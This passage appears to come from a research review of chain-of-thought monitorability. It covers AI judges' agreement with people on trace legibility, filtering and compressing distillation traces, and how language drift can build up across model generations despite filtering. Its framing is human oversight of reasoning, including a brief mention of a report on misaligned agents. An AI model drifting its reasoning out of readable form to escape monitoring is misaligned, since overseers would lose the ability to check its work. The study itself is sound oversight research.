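The weaker model can succeed because the equations contain most of the information and it can ignore "marinade" and "vantage". A student trained on the trace would also learn to use those words.

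A judge could also accept a trace that the weaker-model test would reject. Emmons and colleagues' prompt includes the example "I must compute √25 = 5", given in response to a question about a triangle with legs of 3 and 4. It gets 4 for legibility but only 2 for coverage, because it never explains where the 25 comes from. A judge that scored only legibility would admit many such traces, even if they taught a student to skip steps. On a harder problem, the same kind of gap could leave a weaker model unable to continue. Surface rules take the least compute and are the easiest to audit, but they would admit both kinds of trace. The weaker-model test takes the most compute, and Roytburg and colleagues ran more than two million continuations for their study.

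### How far AI judges agree with people

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) recommends that AI developers publish average legibility scores, on a scale from 0 to 4, from a judge calibrated against human ratings. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish some evidence on legibility but define and measure it differently. Google DeepMind's measure is the closest to the paper's proposal.

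Several 2026 papers compare AI judges with people on the same traces, but on properties other than readability. They report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), the raters judged whether a model mostly tried to solve a problem or concluded that it was unsolvable. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) had a judge and a person decide whether a nudge in the prompt had influenced the answer. Roytburg and colleagues compared their judge's counts of backtracking, where a model abandons one approach for another, with those of two annotators.

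| Question about the trace | Traces | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model mainly try to solve the problem? | 100 | 0.94 |
| Did the nudge influence the answer? | 120 | 0.73 |
| Was there any backtracking? | 60 | 0.71 |
| Exactly how many steps backtracked? | 60 | 0.23 |

Agreement between the judge and the annotators was nearly perfect on the simplest question and poor on the exact count, although they ranked the traces in a broadly similar order. A legibility score from 0 to 4 requires a judgement of degree, so close agreement on yes-or-no questions may not carry over to it. A judge's errors can also be mostly in one direction. In the study of nudges, the judge and the person disagreed on 14 traces, and in 10 of these the judge reported an influence where the person did not.

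A filter also has to accept or reject individual traces, whereas most published legibility scores are averages. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which compares AI judges with two researchers trained in chemistry, treats scores for single traces as noisy and expects somewhat lower agreement on them. Averaging over a model's traces gives a more stable signal, but it doesn't show a developer which traces to discard.

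Unreadable traces may also be rare, which makes a simple agreement rate misleading. If people find 30 of 1,000 traces unreadable, a judge that passes everything agrees with them 97% of the time but has a kappa of 0 and catches none of the 30. A useful check would include extra traces that people find hard to read and report how many the judge rejects.

The strength of the judge also matters. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) asked licensed Korean lawyers and ten language models which legal issues a response had covered and whether its conclusions were right. Strong commercial models agreed well with the lawyers, and weaker open models much less. But this task is closer to scoring coverage than legibility, and legal knowledge helps with it.

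Human checks can miss the hardest cases. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) had native speakers of 11 languages review 179 traces, and found that raters agreed more on whether an answer was right than on why the reasoning had failed. To limit the reviewers' reading time, the study excluded most traces above a length limit, which particularly affected the wordiest model. A similar limit in a readability test would leave out many of the traces that are most tiring to follow.

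Judges also have trouble identifying which parts of a clear trace matter. Du and colleagues fine-tuned a judge to find the steps that changed a model's chance of reaching its final answer. The judge came close to the best achievable score on traces with wrong answers but did poorly on traces with correct answers, which are the ones a filtered corpus keeps.

### When a model can follow what people cannot

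A strong judge may find a trace easy to follow when a person would not. It could infer that "vantage" in the invented trace means something like "view", fill in the missing steps, and give the trace a 4. Emmons and colleagues try to prevent this by telling the judge to imagine a typical person without outside help. This may not be enough, because the judge still has to estimate how hard the text would be for a less capable reader. The researchers acknowledge that the judge's capabilities affect which missing steps it notices when scoring coverage.

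Their results are consistent with this concern. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the more capable of the two judges, gave all five models a higher average legibility score than Gemini 2.5 Flash did, though three of the differences were tiny. Pro may have interpreted more of the difficult passages correctly, or it may have scored more leniently. Only human ratings of the same traces could distinguish between these explanations.

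Davies and Bearman mention a recent OpenAI report on misaligned agents that prints "plain-language interpretations" beside excerpts from the agents' traces. They presume that OpenAI added these because readers would struggle with the originals. If a model can produce such an interpretation, it can extract information from the trace, but a person may still be unable to read the original. A developer who accepts traces into a corpus because a strong judge can explain them could therefore include some that people can't read.

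Using a weaker model as the reader reduces this risk but does not remove it, because even a weak model does not read like a person. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, compared models and people as readers. They removed explicit statements of the answer from traces for medical calculations, then gave the traces to five models. They also asked 15 researchers in computer science or healthcare to rate traces from four set-ups. The raters generally preferred the traces that led different models to the same answer.

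The models' accuracy predicted people's ratings less well. This matters for filtering because transfer utility depends on correct answers. With traces from GPT-OSS-20B, the five models answered 39% of the questions correctly on average, about the same as the 38% they achieved with traces from DAPO-Qwen-32B, but participants rated the GPT-OSS traces as significantly less clear. Pal and colleagues caution that they tested only four set-ups, and the participants rated the explanations without having to use them.

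Roytburg and colleagues leave human readability for future work. A direct test would give people the same partial traces that the weaker models received and ask them to finish the problems. The most informative traces would be those that the models could use but people could not, because a filter based on either an AI judge or a weaker model might let them through.

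## What student models learn from readable and less readable traces

Training only on readable traces may make the student less accurate, because filtering leaves fewer examples and the traces that people find hard to follow may contain useful reasoning. Several experiments have measured parts of this loss of accuracy, but most also changed the length or content of the traces, so the effect of readability itself is hard to isolate.

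### Traces for students and traces for people

*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared four kinds of trace, both as training data and as reading material for people. The questions came from CoTemp QA, a dataset about events that overlap in time. A typical question lists a man's jobs with their dates and asks where else he worked while employed at a particular university.

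DeepSeek-R1 answered the training questions, and the team kept the traces that led to correct answers. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then wrote a summary and a separate explanation of each trace. A rule-based program also built short traces, each containing the time relation the question is about, such as "during", and a quotation of the fact that answers the question.

The students were Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. R1's raw traces produced the highest accuracy for every student except Qwen3-8B, and the rule-built traces produced the lowest.

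The team also recruited 100 people online and split them into four groups of 25. Each group saw one kind of trace and rated five examples on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives some of the ratings. Higher scores are better in the first three rows and worse in the last two.

| | R1 traces | Summaries | Explanations | Rule-built traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
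| Understood why the model reached its answer | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| Found no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

Training on the traces people liked least produced the best student models. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should design the text a model trains on separately from the text a user reads.

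The low ratings for R1 probably have little to do with drifted language. The paper describes R1's traces as verbose, meandering and unstructured, which are problems of length and organisation. R1 averaged about 3.4 on the interpretability statements, slightly above the middle of the scale, but close to the maximum for mental demand. Readers could apparently follow the reasoning with a lot of effort, as we would expect if the traces were long and rambling but in ordinary English. The summaries can't show whether odd wording also lowered the ratings, because they changed both the length and the wording. To test for drift, researchers would have to give two groups of readers the same steps at the same length, with odd wording in only one version.

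The accuracy results are also hard to attribute to readability, because the rule-built traces contain almost no working. Each has a named relation and a quoted fact, but no comparison of dates. In a separate test on the same dataset, Qwen3-1.7B reached 60.3% when trained on answers alone and 52.9% when trained with the rule-built traces. The student gave the wrong relation more than half the time, which suggests that the format added a difficult, unnecessary step. Accuracy was 63.9% with traces in the same format that had deliberately wrong relations and facts but the right answers.

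On another dataset, built from real search queries, a similar two-step format raised the same student's accuracy from 3.4% to 26.3%. A clear format can evidently help or hurt, depending on whether its steps are useful for the task.

The training set-up also limited each example to 1,024 tokens, about a sixth of the average mathematics trace in DeepSeek's corpus. The study shows that people can dislike a trace that teaches well, but it doesn't show that student models benefit from strange language.

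### The OpenThoughts filter experiments

*Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* tests filters more directly. The paper comes from the OpenThoughts project, which builds public training data for reasoning models. The project's team ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on how to choose questions, teachers and answers. In the main experiments, the team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples and averaged the model's accuracy over eight benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science.

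To test answer filters, the team had R1 write 63,200 answers in each subject, applied one filter at a time, and sampled 31,600 of the answers that passed. Some filters kept the shortest or longest answers to each question, or those that agreed with the majority. Another kept the answers that GPT-4o-mini judged correct. The team also trained a small text classifier to prefer answers that resembled R1's over those that resembled GPT-4o-mini's.

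Two filters resemble DeepSeek's readability rules for the R1 corpus. One used GPT-4o-mini to check whether an answer was in a single language, and the other used it to check for paragraphs of more than 750 words. The table shows average accuracy across the eight benchmarks.

| Training questions | No filter (63,200 answers) | Random half | One language only | No long paragraphs | Best filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
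| Mathematics | 41.9 | 41.6 | 41.1 | 38.0 | 41.1 (shortest answers, or one language) |
| Programming | 42.2 | 39.8 | 40.6 | 30.3 | 42.3 (text classifier) |
| Science | 38.3 | 36.5 | 37.4 | 35.9 | 37.5 (longest answers) |

No filter clearly beat the unfiltered data, so the team did not filter answers for its final dataset, OpenThoughts3, which has 1.2 million examples. But the unfiltered sets were twice as large as the filtered ones, so a random half of the unfiltered data would be a fairer comparison.

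Compared with a random half, the language filter lowered the average score by 0.5 points for mathematics and raised it by 0.8 for programming and 0.9 for science. With standard errors of 0.3 to 0.5 points on each score, these differences are too small and inconsistent to show a real effect. At this scale, training only on answers in one language seems to lower scores little, if at all.

However, the filter may have had little to remove. In Li and colleagues' tests, QwQ-32B-Preview rarely mixed languages on English problems. If R1 was similarly consistent on the OpenThoughts questions, the filtered set would have been almost the same as a random one. The result would then be weak evidence about how filtering affects a corpus with a lot of mixing. The project calls the filter "Removing Non-English Answers", but the prompt only checks for a single language, so an answer entirely in Chinese could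 have passed.

The filter for long paragraphs hurt performance far more. Applied to programming questions, it lowered the average by 9.5 points compared with a random half. Applied to mathematics questions, it barely changed mathematics accuracy (64.5% against 64.8%) but lowered accuracy on the programming benchmarks from 14.9% to 5.7%.

Paragraph breaks alone are unlikely to matter this much. Language models also count words poorly, so GPT-4o-mini may have rejected long answers in general. This is a guess, but another OpenThoughts experiment shows that removing long traces can lower a student's score. The team started with 12,000 examples averaging about 11,600 tokens and removed every trace above a length limit. The student's score on AIME 2024 fell from 34.0% to 22.0% with a limit of 8,192 tokens, and to 16.7% with a limit of 2,048. Some of the loss may have come from having fewer examples.

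In a related test, the OpenThoughts team removed self-reflection from the traces, using cues such as "wait" and "but wait", and the student's AIME score fell to 5.0%. The edit cut the average trace from 11,593 tokens to 328, so it must have removed most of the reasoning around the cues as well. That would explain why the drop was much larger than in the experiment by Du, Kisačanin and colleagues, where deleting the ten most common reasoning phrases lowered the score by less than a point.

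Filtering for correctness did not help consistently either. Compared with a random half, keeping only the answers GPT-4o-mini judged correct lowered the average score by 1.6 points for mathematics and 0.9 for science, but raised it by 0.9 for programming. This agrees with the earlier evidence that students can learn long reasoning from traces that end in wrong answers.

The OpenThoughts team judged its filters by the student's accuracy, and by that standard, dropping the language filter was reasonable. As a result, anyone who trains on OpenThoughts3 gets traces that were not filtered for readability, and the benchmark scores would not show whether the student had picked up odd language from them.

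### Rewriting traces instead of rejecting them

When a filter rejects a trace, the student loses all the reasoning in it. Rewriting can keep the reasoning while changing how it reads, as DeepSeek did for its cold-start data. Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) tested drastic rewriting at scale in *Compress-Distill*. They wanted to make training cheaper, so they asked for shorter traces, not necessarily clearer ones.

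Two large teachers, Qwen3.5-397B and gpt-oss-120B, each produced about 283,000 correct traces. Two other models, Llama-3.3-70B and Ministral-3-14B, then rewrote every trace, following a prompt to shorten it while keeping the essential steps, key insights and final answer. The rewritten traces averaged between 9% and 21% of the original length.

In an invented example for the pens problem, the original trace might read, "Seven boxes of 12, so 84. Wait, is it 12 in each box? Yes. The shop sells five, leaving 79. Check: 79 plus five is 84." A rewrite could compress this to "7 × 12 = 84; 84 − 5 = 79." The compressed version is easier to read, but it gives a student model no example of rechecking the problem or verifying the answer.

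The table shows the accuracy of students after full fine-tuning, which updates all of a model's parameters. The tests covered mathematics, science, medicine and common sense, plus some tasks unlike those in training.

| Teacher | Student | Raw traces (%) | Compressed by Llama (%) | Compressed by Ministral (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 53.2 | 48.1 | 50.0 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5 | 66.5 | 65.2 |
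| | Qwen3.5-9B | 86.6 | 83.4 | 81.7 |
| | gpt-oss-20B | 81.5 | 76.9 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 57.7 | 51.9 | 51.6 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 75.4 | 66.9 | 67.1 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 86.6 | 83.0 | 81.7 |
| | gpt-oss-20B | 84.4 | 77.6 | 76.7 |

Students trained on raw traces scored highest in every row, and in six further comparisons that used LoRA, a method that uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added parameters. Across all 14 comparisons, students trained on the better of the two compressed sets scored 2.2 to 8.3 points lower than those trained on raw traces. But training on compressed traces was 2.0 to 7.6 times faster, and the students then wrote much shorter traces themselves.

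Each student made one pass through its data, so the students on compressed traces trained on only 12% to 30% as many tokens. To test whether the content of the rewrites mattered, Griot and colleagues cut Qwen's raw traces to the length of Ministral's versions. The Llama student and the smallest Qwen student, when trained with LoRA, did substantially worse on these truncated traces. The two larger students did about as well on them as on Ministral's versions, but no better than on Llama's. Rewriting therefore usually kept more of the useful reasoning than cutting the trace short.

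Compression helped in one case. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on Qwen's traces, scored 67.1% in mathematics with the raw versions and 70.2% with Llama's compressed ones. The student trained on raw traces often reached the 8,192-token limit before answering. But in medicine, compression lowered the scores of the three larger students by 4.7 to 8.5 points. The team suggests that medical traces contain many facts and little repetition, so each deleted word matters more.

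These losses are a poor estimate of the loss a readability edit would cause. Replacing "marinade" and "vantage" with ordinary words would change a small part of a trace, while the compressors removed between 79% and 91% of the text on average. None of the experiments in this section compared oddly worded traces with full-length rewrites in ordinary language.

### Choosing traces that suit the student

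How useful a trace is for training also depends on the student. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, collected solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems from 11 teachers and trained five students on each teacher's traces. Stronger teachers did not always produce better students. DeepSeek-R1 outscored QwQ-32B on the test problems, 91.1% to 85.2%, but a student based on Qwen3-4B scored 55.8% after training on R1's traces and 61.2% after training on QwQ's. The OpenThoughts team also found QwQ-32B to be a better teacher than R1.

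The team argues that a good trace should contain something new for the student without being completely foreign to it. To measure this, they run the student over a finished trace and record two numbers for each token. Surprisal is $-\log p_k$, where $p_k$ is the probability that the student gave to the token. Rank is the token's position in the student's list of possible next tokens, ordered from the most to the least probable. The rank-surprisal ratio of the trace is

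$$\text{RSR}=\frac{\sum_k \min(\text{rank}_k,\,100)}{\sum_k -\log p_k}.$$

A lower ratio is better. It identifies traces whose tokens are fairly improbable for the student but still rank near the top of its predictions.

For each student, the team ranked the 11 teachers by this ratio and by the student's accuracy after training, then compared the two rankings. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when they are reversed, averaged 0.86 in absolute value. The corresponding figure was 0.52 for an AI judge's quality rating, 0.49 for surprisal alone, 0.33 for the share of correct answers, and 0.23 for the teacher's own accuracy.

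The ratio also worked for choosing individual traces. A Qwen3-14B student scored 78.6% when trained on the trace with the lowest ratio among 33 candidates for each problem. It scored 73.4% with traces chosen by the judge's rating and 70.2% with traces chosen at random.

Some caution is warranted because the correlation for each student is based on only 11 teachers and almost all of the tests were in mathematics. The correlation also depends on capping the rank at 100. The average fell to 0.70 with a cap of 50 and to 0.82 with a cap of 500.

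The ratio does not measure readability, and it could improve or worsen when a trace contains unusual language. Suppose a trace so far ends with "Seven boxes of 12 make 84 pens," and the student is a Qwen model that knows Chinese. The probabilities and ranks below are invented.

| Next word | Probability | Rank | Surprisal | Rank divided by surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "so" | 0.6 | 1 | 0.51 | 2.0 |
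| "所以" ("so") | 0.05 | 4 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| "marinade" | 0.000001 | 5,000, capped at 100 | 13.8 | 7.2 |

If the ranks of the other tokens add up to 198 and their surprisals to 66, the ratio without the new word is 3.0. Adding "so" lowers it to 2.99 and "所以" lowers it to 2.93, while "marinade" raises it to 3.73. A developer who chose the trace with the lowest ratio would therefore prefer the one that switches into Chinese and reject the one with the nonsense word.

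A simulation by Yang and colleagues supports this reading, although it did not involve human languages. Their artificial student knew two patterns of text, one dominant and one less common. Traces from the less common pattern had the best average token-level ratio, 1.30, compared with 1.69 for the dominant pattern and 2.23 for a pattern foreign to the student. For a bilingual model that usually reasons in English, Chinese could easily be the less common pattern.

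For a student that is weak in Chinese, "所以" would rank much lower and could count against the trace. The ratio would probably do little to filter out ordinary words with shifted meanings, such as "cost" in "Seven boxes of 12 cost 84 pens," because common words usually rank fairly high. It might also penalize a strange word less when a trace repeats it, since the earlier uses can make the word more predictable to the student. If the student has already learned the odd language, such words will be more predictable from their first use.

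In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) measure the fit between trace and student more directly, by showing the student 25%, 50% or 75% of a correct solution and testing how often it can finish the problem. This resembles the transfer test by Roytburg and colleagues, but the reader is the model that will train on the trace. On the same 1,000 solutions, the success rate rose from 71.0% for a student with 0.6 billion parameters to 91.9% for one with 4 billion. On the solutions that the smallest student found hardest, it rose from 48.0% to 84.8%. A filter based on this test would therefore let more traces through as students became more capable, even if people found the traces no easier to read.

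Less readable traces sometimes make poor training data too. Students in the study by Yang and colleagues learned relatively little from the two GPT-OSS teachers. In the earlier reading tests, GPT-OSS traces had also helped weaker models little, and people had rated them unclear. However, with raw traces, every student in *Compress-Distill* did at least as well with gpt-oss-120B as with the larger Qwen teacher. The Qwen traces were about twice as long, and the teachers and tasks differed between the studies, so there is no simple rule linking a trace's clarity to its training value.

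### What a readability filter costs in accuracy

In these experiments, the large losses in student performance came when developers removed reasoning by dropping long traces, compressing them, or replacing them with a template that left out the working. The one filter aimed at mixed languages had no clear effect. A developer can probably require consistent, ordinary wording with little loss of accuracy, provided that the filter doesn't also select for short or simple reasoning.

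Rejecting traces still reduces the amount of data. The OpenThoughts results give a rough idea of the effect, because the random half differed from the unfiltered set only in size. Halving the data lowered average accuracy by 0.3 points for mathematics, 2.4 for programming and 1.8 for science. A filter that rejected half of a similarly sized corpus might lower accuracy by about as much if it removed traces more or less at random. The developer could avoid most of that loss by sampling more answers, and sampling was a small part of the cost of training R1.

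The loss could be larger if odd language is concentrated in the solutions to hard problems. Wang and colleagues found that R1 mixed languages more on harder puzzles. If a model's only correct answers to a problem mix languages, a strict filter removes that problem from the corpus, and the student gets no example of how to solve it. More sampling might not produce a clean solution, but a full-length rewrite could save the example. Developers could also apply the language filter first and then use the rank-surprisal ratio to choose among the remaining traces.

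Besides accuracy, a developer might want traces that people can follow well enough to supervise the model. A language filter alone won't ensure that. Readers in the study by Bhambri and colleagues found R1's traces exhausting, and strange words were apparently not the cause. The traces that seem best for training may therefore be tiring to check even when they are in plain English.

Writing a separate text for users would solve this problem for people who want to understand an answer. It is much less useful to an overseer looking for mistakes or misconduct, who needs access to the original reasoning because a summary can leave out the step that matters.

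A readability filter that has no effect on benchmark scores could still make oversight much easier, or it could make no difference to oversight either. Researchers could test this by training one student on filtered traces and another on unfiltered ones, planting errors in the reasoning of both, and counting how many a human reader catches.

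## Whether cleaning each generation's data stops drift from building up

Drift builds up over successive models if each round of training adds more of it than cleaning removes. No published study appears to have measured this directly by tracking the readability of traces over several rounds of reinforcement learning and distillation. The available evidence is three theorems by Sullivan and Koller, some simple arithmetic, and experiments that repeat only part of the cycle or measure something other than readability.

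### Drift as a distance from human language

Let $P(z,y\mid x)$ be the probability that a person given problem $x$ would write the trace $z$ and the answer $y$, and let $\pi(z,y\mid x)$ be the probability that the model would write them. Sullivan and Koller define the model's language drift as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{z,y}P(z,y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{P(z,y\mid x)}{\pi(z,y\mid x)}\right].$$

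The sum in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The formula averages it over the problems that people pose. The drift is large when the model is much less likely than a person to write the solutions that people write. If the model is as likely as a person to write each of them, the drift is zero. If it is half as likely, the drift is ln 2, or 0.69, and if it is a tenth as likely, the drift is 2.3.

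Text that no person would write adds to drift only because it displaces human text. A model that produces such text 20% of the time, and otherwise writes like a person, has a drift of −ln 0.8, or about 0.22.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, because the human distribution $P$ is unknown. Sullivan and Koller treat $P$ as a fixed reference point in their proofs. The quantity also doesn't measure readability, since even clear text counts as drift if the model writes it much more often than people do.

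### What each kind of training allows

Sullivan and Koller's first theorem concerns outcome-based reinforcement learning, which they represent as any sequence of models whose expected reward never falls. They prove that the drift in such a sequence has no upper limit, whatever the starting model.

The proof uses an imaginary model that always gives the right answer, but only after the trace that people would be least likely to write. Sullivan and Koller blend this model with the starting model, which makes up $1/(n+1)$ of the $n$th blend. As $n$ grows, the expected reward never falls, but the starting model's text becomes rarer. By the $n$th blend, the drift has grown by about $\ln(n+1)$. When the starting model makes up 1% of the blend, this increase is about 4.6, and it can keep rising.

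The theorem shows that the reward permits unlimited drift, but training may never produce it. Sullivan and Koller cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model. The theorem also assumes a reward for correct answers alone, so it does not cover training with a language-consistency reward.

The second theorem concerns supervised fine-tuning, represented as any sequence of models whose fit to a fixed dataset never gets worse. Here the drift stays below a finite bound. The proof assumes that the training examples come from a distribution $D$ that gives at least a little probability to every possible solution, including all those that people might write. A model that fits $D$ at least as well as it did at the start cannot make any of those solutions vanishingly rare. The bound is

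$$\gamma=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[r_D\big(\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,D)+r_{\max}\,\mathrm{KL}(D\,\|\,\pi_0)+r_{\max}-r_{\min}\big)\Big].$$

The first KL term is the distance between human language and the dataset, and the second is the distance between the dataset and the starting model $\pi_0$. The largest and smallest values of $P/D$ over all possible solutions are $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$, and $r_D$ is the largest such ratio for the problems.

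A finite bound can still be too large to be useful. If people write some solution once in a thousand attempts and the dataset's distribution produces it once in a billion, $r_{\max}$ is at least a million.

Strict filtering can even remove the bound. DeepSeek rejected traces with long paragraphs, which people sometimes write. If the filter rejects every such trace, $D$ assigns zero probability to solutions with long paragraphs, and the proof no longer applies. A developer may not mind losing long paragraphs, though, so the formal measure is only loosely tied to readability.

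The theorem's main limitation for distillation is that it covers only one training run on one dataset. In a chain of models, $D$ is the filtered output of the previous model, so each generation has its own bound. The first theorem doesn't limit how far the teacher can drift, so if the filter misses the drift, $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,D)$ has no limit either. Each student's drift has a finite bound, but the bounds can grow without limit across generations. Restarting from the base model changes $\pi_0$ but not the distance between human language and the dataset.

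### Does less drift have to mean lower accuracy?

The third theorem suggests that developers cannot limit drift for free. For any limit $\varepsilon$ on drift, Sullivan and Koller prove that some looser limit $\delta$ allows a higher expected reward:

$$\max_{\mathrm{LD}(\pi)\le\delta}R(\pi)\;>\;\max_{\mathrm{LD}(\pi)\le\varepsilon}R(\pi).$$

A model that always gives the best answer gets the highest possible reward. People sometimes give other answers, so this model has infinite drift under the definition. Any model with finite drift can therefore increase its reward by moving slightly closer to this model.

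However, this drift can happen without making any trace harder to read. Suppose people write a clear, correct solution to a problem 90% of the time and a clear but wrong one 10% of the time. A model writes the same kinds of solution and differs from people only in how often it is wrong.

| Model's error rate | Drift |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.14 |
| 0.1% | 0.37 |
| 0.0001% | 1.06 |

The drift grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero, even though every trace is as clear as a person's. In this example, the theorem only rules out a model that makes fewer mistakes than people but is exactly as likely as they are to write any given solution.

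Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in their proof can lie entirely in the answers, but they argue that this would still be a real change in language. If a model kept to human traces but gave correct answers on a task that people usually get wrong, it would have to attach those answers to wrong reasoning, and the words of the trace would no longer mean what they originally did. But the model could instead write correct solutions that people can follow but rarely find themselves. The definition also counts this as drift, though an overseer would have no reason to object to it.

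The theorem also does not establish how much a given limit would reduce the reward. In the table, reducing the error rate from 0.1% to 0.0001% almost triples the drift and raises accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points. On a hard task, the same increase in drift might bring a much larger gain. Sullivan and Koller do not determine how steep this trade-off is, and they have not tested the third theorem experimentally. They suggest that it may explain why DeepSeek's language reward slightly lowered performance, but the R3S results suggest that weak skills in the target language are another cause of such losses.

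### Familiar tasks, unfamiliar tasks and different seeds

Sullivan and Koller suspect that drift arises mainly when a model has to discover a new way of solving problems. If the model already has the skill, reinforcement learning can make successful behavior more common without changing the model's language much.

The test used three small base models and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with worked solutions. Each model was trained five times with reinforcement learning and five times with supervised fine-tuning on the solutions, with the random seed changed between runs.

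Qwen2.5-1.5B was already fairly familiar with the task. Before training, its first answer was correct on 41% of problems, but it often failed to stop there and went on to write more questions. The reward depended on the last answer in the response, so the model had to learn largely to stop after the first. The Llama and Gemma models could solve very few of the problems before training and had more to learn.

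The legibility test adapts the partial-trace method of Roytburg and colleagues. Three small instruction-tuned models saw up to nine-tenths of each trace, without the problem, and had to guess the answer it was leading to. A guess counted as successful if it matched the original model's answer, whether or not that answer was right. In a second test, the readers were models trained the same way as the writer but with different seeds.

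In the table, the base accuracy combines cases where the first or last answer was correct. Each legibility figure is the area under the curve for reinforcement learning minus that for fine-tuning, so a negative number means reinforcement learning produced less legible traces. The signs and relative sizes are easier to interpret than the values themselves.

| | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
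|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training | 8% | 3% | 61% |
| After reinforcement learning | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility to other models, best checkpoints | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Legibility to other models, similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| Legibility across seeds, best checkpoints | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |
| Legibility across seeds, similar accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | +0.39 |

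The results fit the hypothesis. Reinforcement learning made traces less legible for the two models unfamiliar with the task, but made almost no difference for Qwen. The gap remained among checkpoints of similar accuracy, so accuracy alone does not explain it.

The evidence is still thin. The task was familiar to only one of the three models, and that model came from a different family than the other two and was somewhat larger, so familiarity may not explain the difference. The supervised runs trained on ready-made worked solutions. The experiment did not test what happens in distillation, where the student imitates another model's traces, which may already contain drift.

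Sullivan and Koller conclude from the tests across seeds that each run of reinforcement learning on Llama and Gemma developed its own unusual language. If so, a filter tuned to one generation's odd phrases could miss the next generation's, and a model trained on the same problems might not be a reliable reader. But the scores could also be low because the traces confused every reader, not because each run had a distinct style. Comparing vocabulary and phrasing directly across the runs would help distinguish these explanations.

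If unfamiliar tasks cause most drift, distillation could reduce it. A student that has learned from good traces can already solve many similar problems, so it has less to learn during later reinforcement learning. The reduction may be limited, since DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter student began to mix languages again during further reinforcement learning. Developers who want each generation to be more capable will also move on to harder problems, which will be unfamiliar to the student.

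### How small leaks can add up

The filtering example from the section on the R1 corpus extends to several generations. As before, 20% of a model's correct traces are faulty, which here means unreadable, and the filter removes 90% of those. If it also wrongly removes 5% of the readable traces, about 2.6% of the remaining corpus is unreadable.

Now suppose a new student learns from this corpus and writes unreadable traces 2.6% of the time. Another round of reinforcement learning makes 20% of its readable traces unreadable, and the same filter prepares the next corpus. Let $u$ be the number of unreadable traces for each readable one in the current corpus. The next corpus then has

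$$u'=\frac{m}{1-f}\cdot\frac{u+a}{1-a},$$

where $a$ is the share of readable traces that reinforcement learning makes unreadable, $m$ is the share of unreadable traces that the filter misses, and $f$ is the share of readable traces that it wrongly rejects.

The table shows the percentage of unreadable traces in each filtered corpus. In the last row, the filter cannot detect the drift, so it rejects drifted traces no more often than good ones.

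| Unreadable traces caught | 1st corpus | 2nd | 3rd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.6 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 50% | 11.6 | 17.9 | 21.6 | 25.2 | 27.5 |
| None detected | 20.0 | 36.0 | 48.8 | 67.2 | 89.3 |

With the better filter, drift soon stops building up. Even a filter that catches half of the unreadable traces holds their share below 28%. More generally, the share levels off below 100% if

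$$m<(1-a)(1-f).$$

With the values above, the filter has to catch more than 24% of the unreadable traces.

Undetectable drift keeps accumulating. If people would never write the drifted traces and the rest of the corpus resembles human writing, the corpus's drift on Sullivan and Koller's scale grows by 0.22 with every generation. The total drift has no limit, even though each fine-tuning run can add only a finite amount.

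Even small additions of faults can build up. If each round adds a fault that the filter can't detect to 2% of the traces that don't yet have one, about 18% of the corpus will have such faults after ten rounds. A developer who monitored only the faults that the filter tests for could see a stable, low rate throughout.

Some of Sullivan and Koller's examples are plausible cases of this kind of drift. In one problem, Aaron has 25 jewels and Siobhan has two fewer. A Llama model trained with reinforcement learning calculated her total as "2 - 25 = 23". In another, Lily has 50 friends and Amy has 20 more. A Gemma model gave Lily "50 + 50 = 100 friends", then added 20 to reach the correct combined total of 120. Both traces would pass DeepSeek's surface rules, but checking each step would catch the errors.

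The example assumes that reinforcement learning adds the same amount of drift each time. It could add less as tasks become familiar, or more if the odd language helps the model find correct answers. The example also assumes that the filter stays equally good, although new kinds of drift could make it miss more. Finally, it treats each trace as either readable or unreadable, so it doesn't account for traces becoming slightly harder to follow with every round.

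### How closely students copy their training text

The example also assumes that a student reproduces a fault about as often as it appears in the corpus. A chemistry study provides some support for this. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict the product of a chemical reaction. They first fine-tuned it on 40,000 traces from a larger model, Kimi K3, and then on its own traces that reached the correct product. Finally, they trained it to prefer its correct traces to its incorrect ones.

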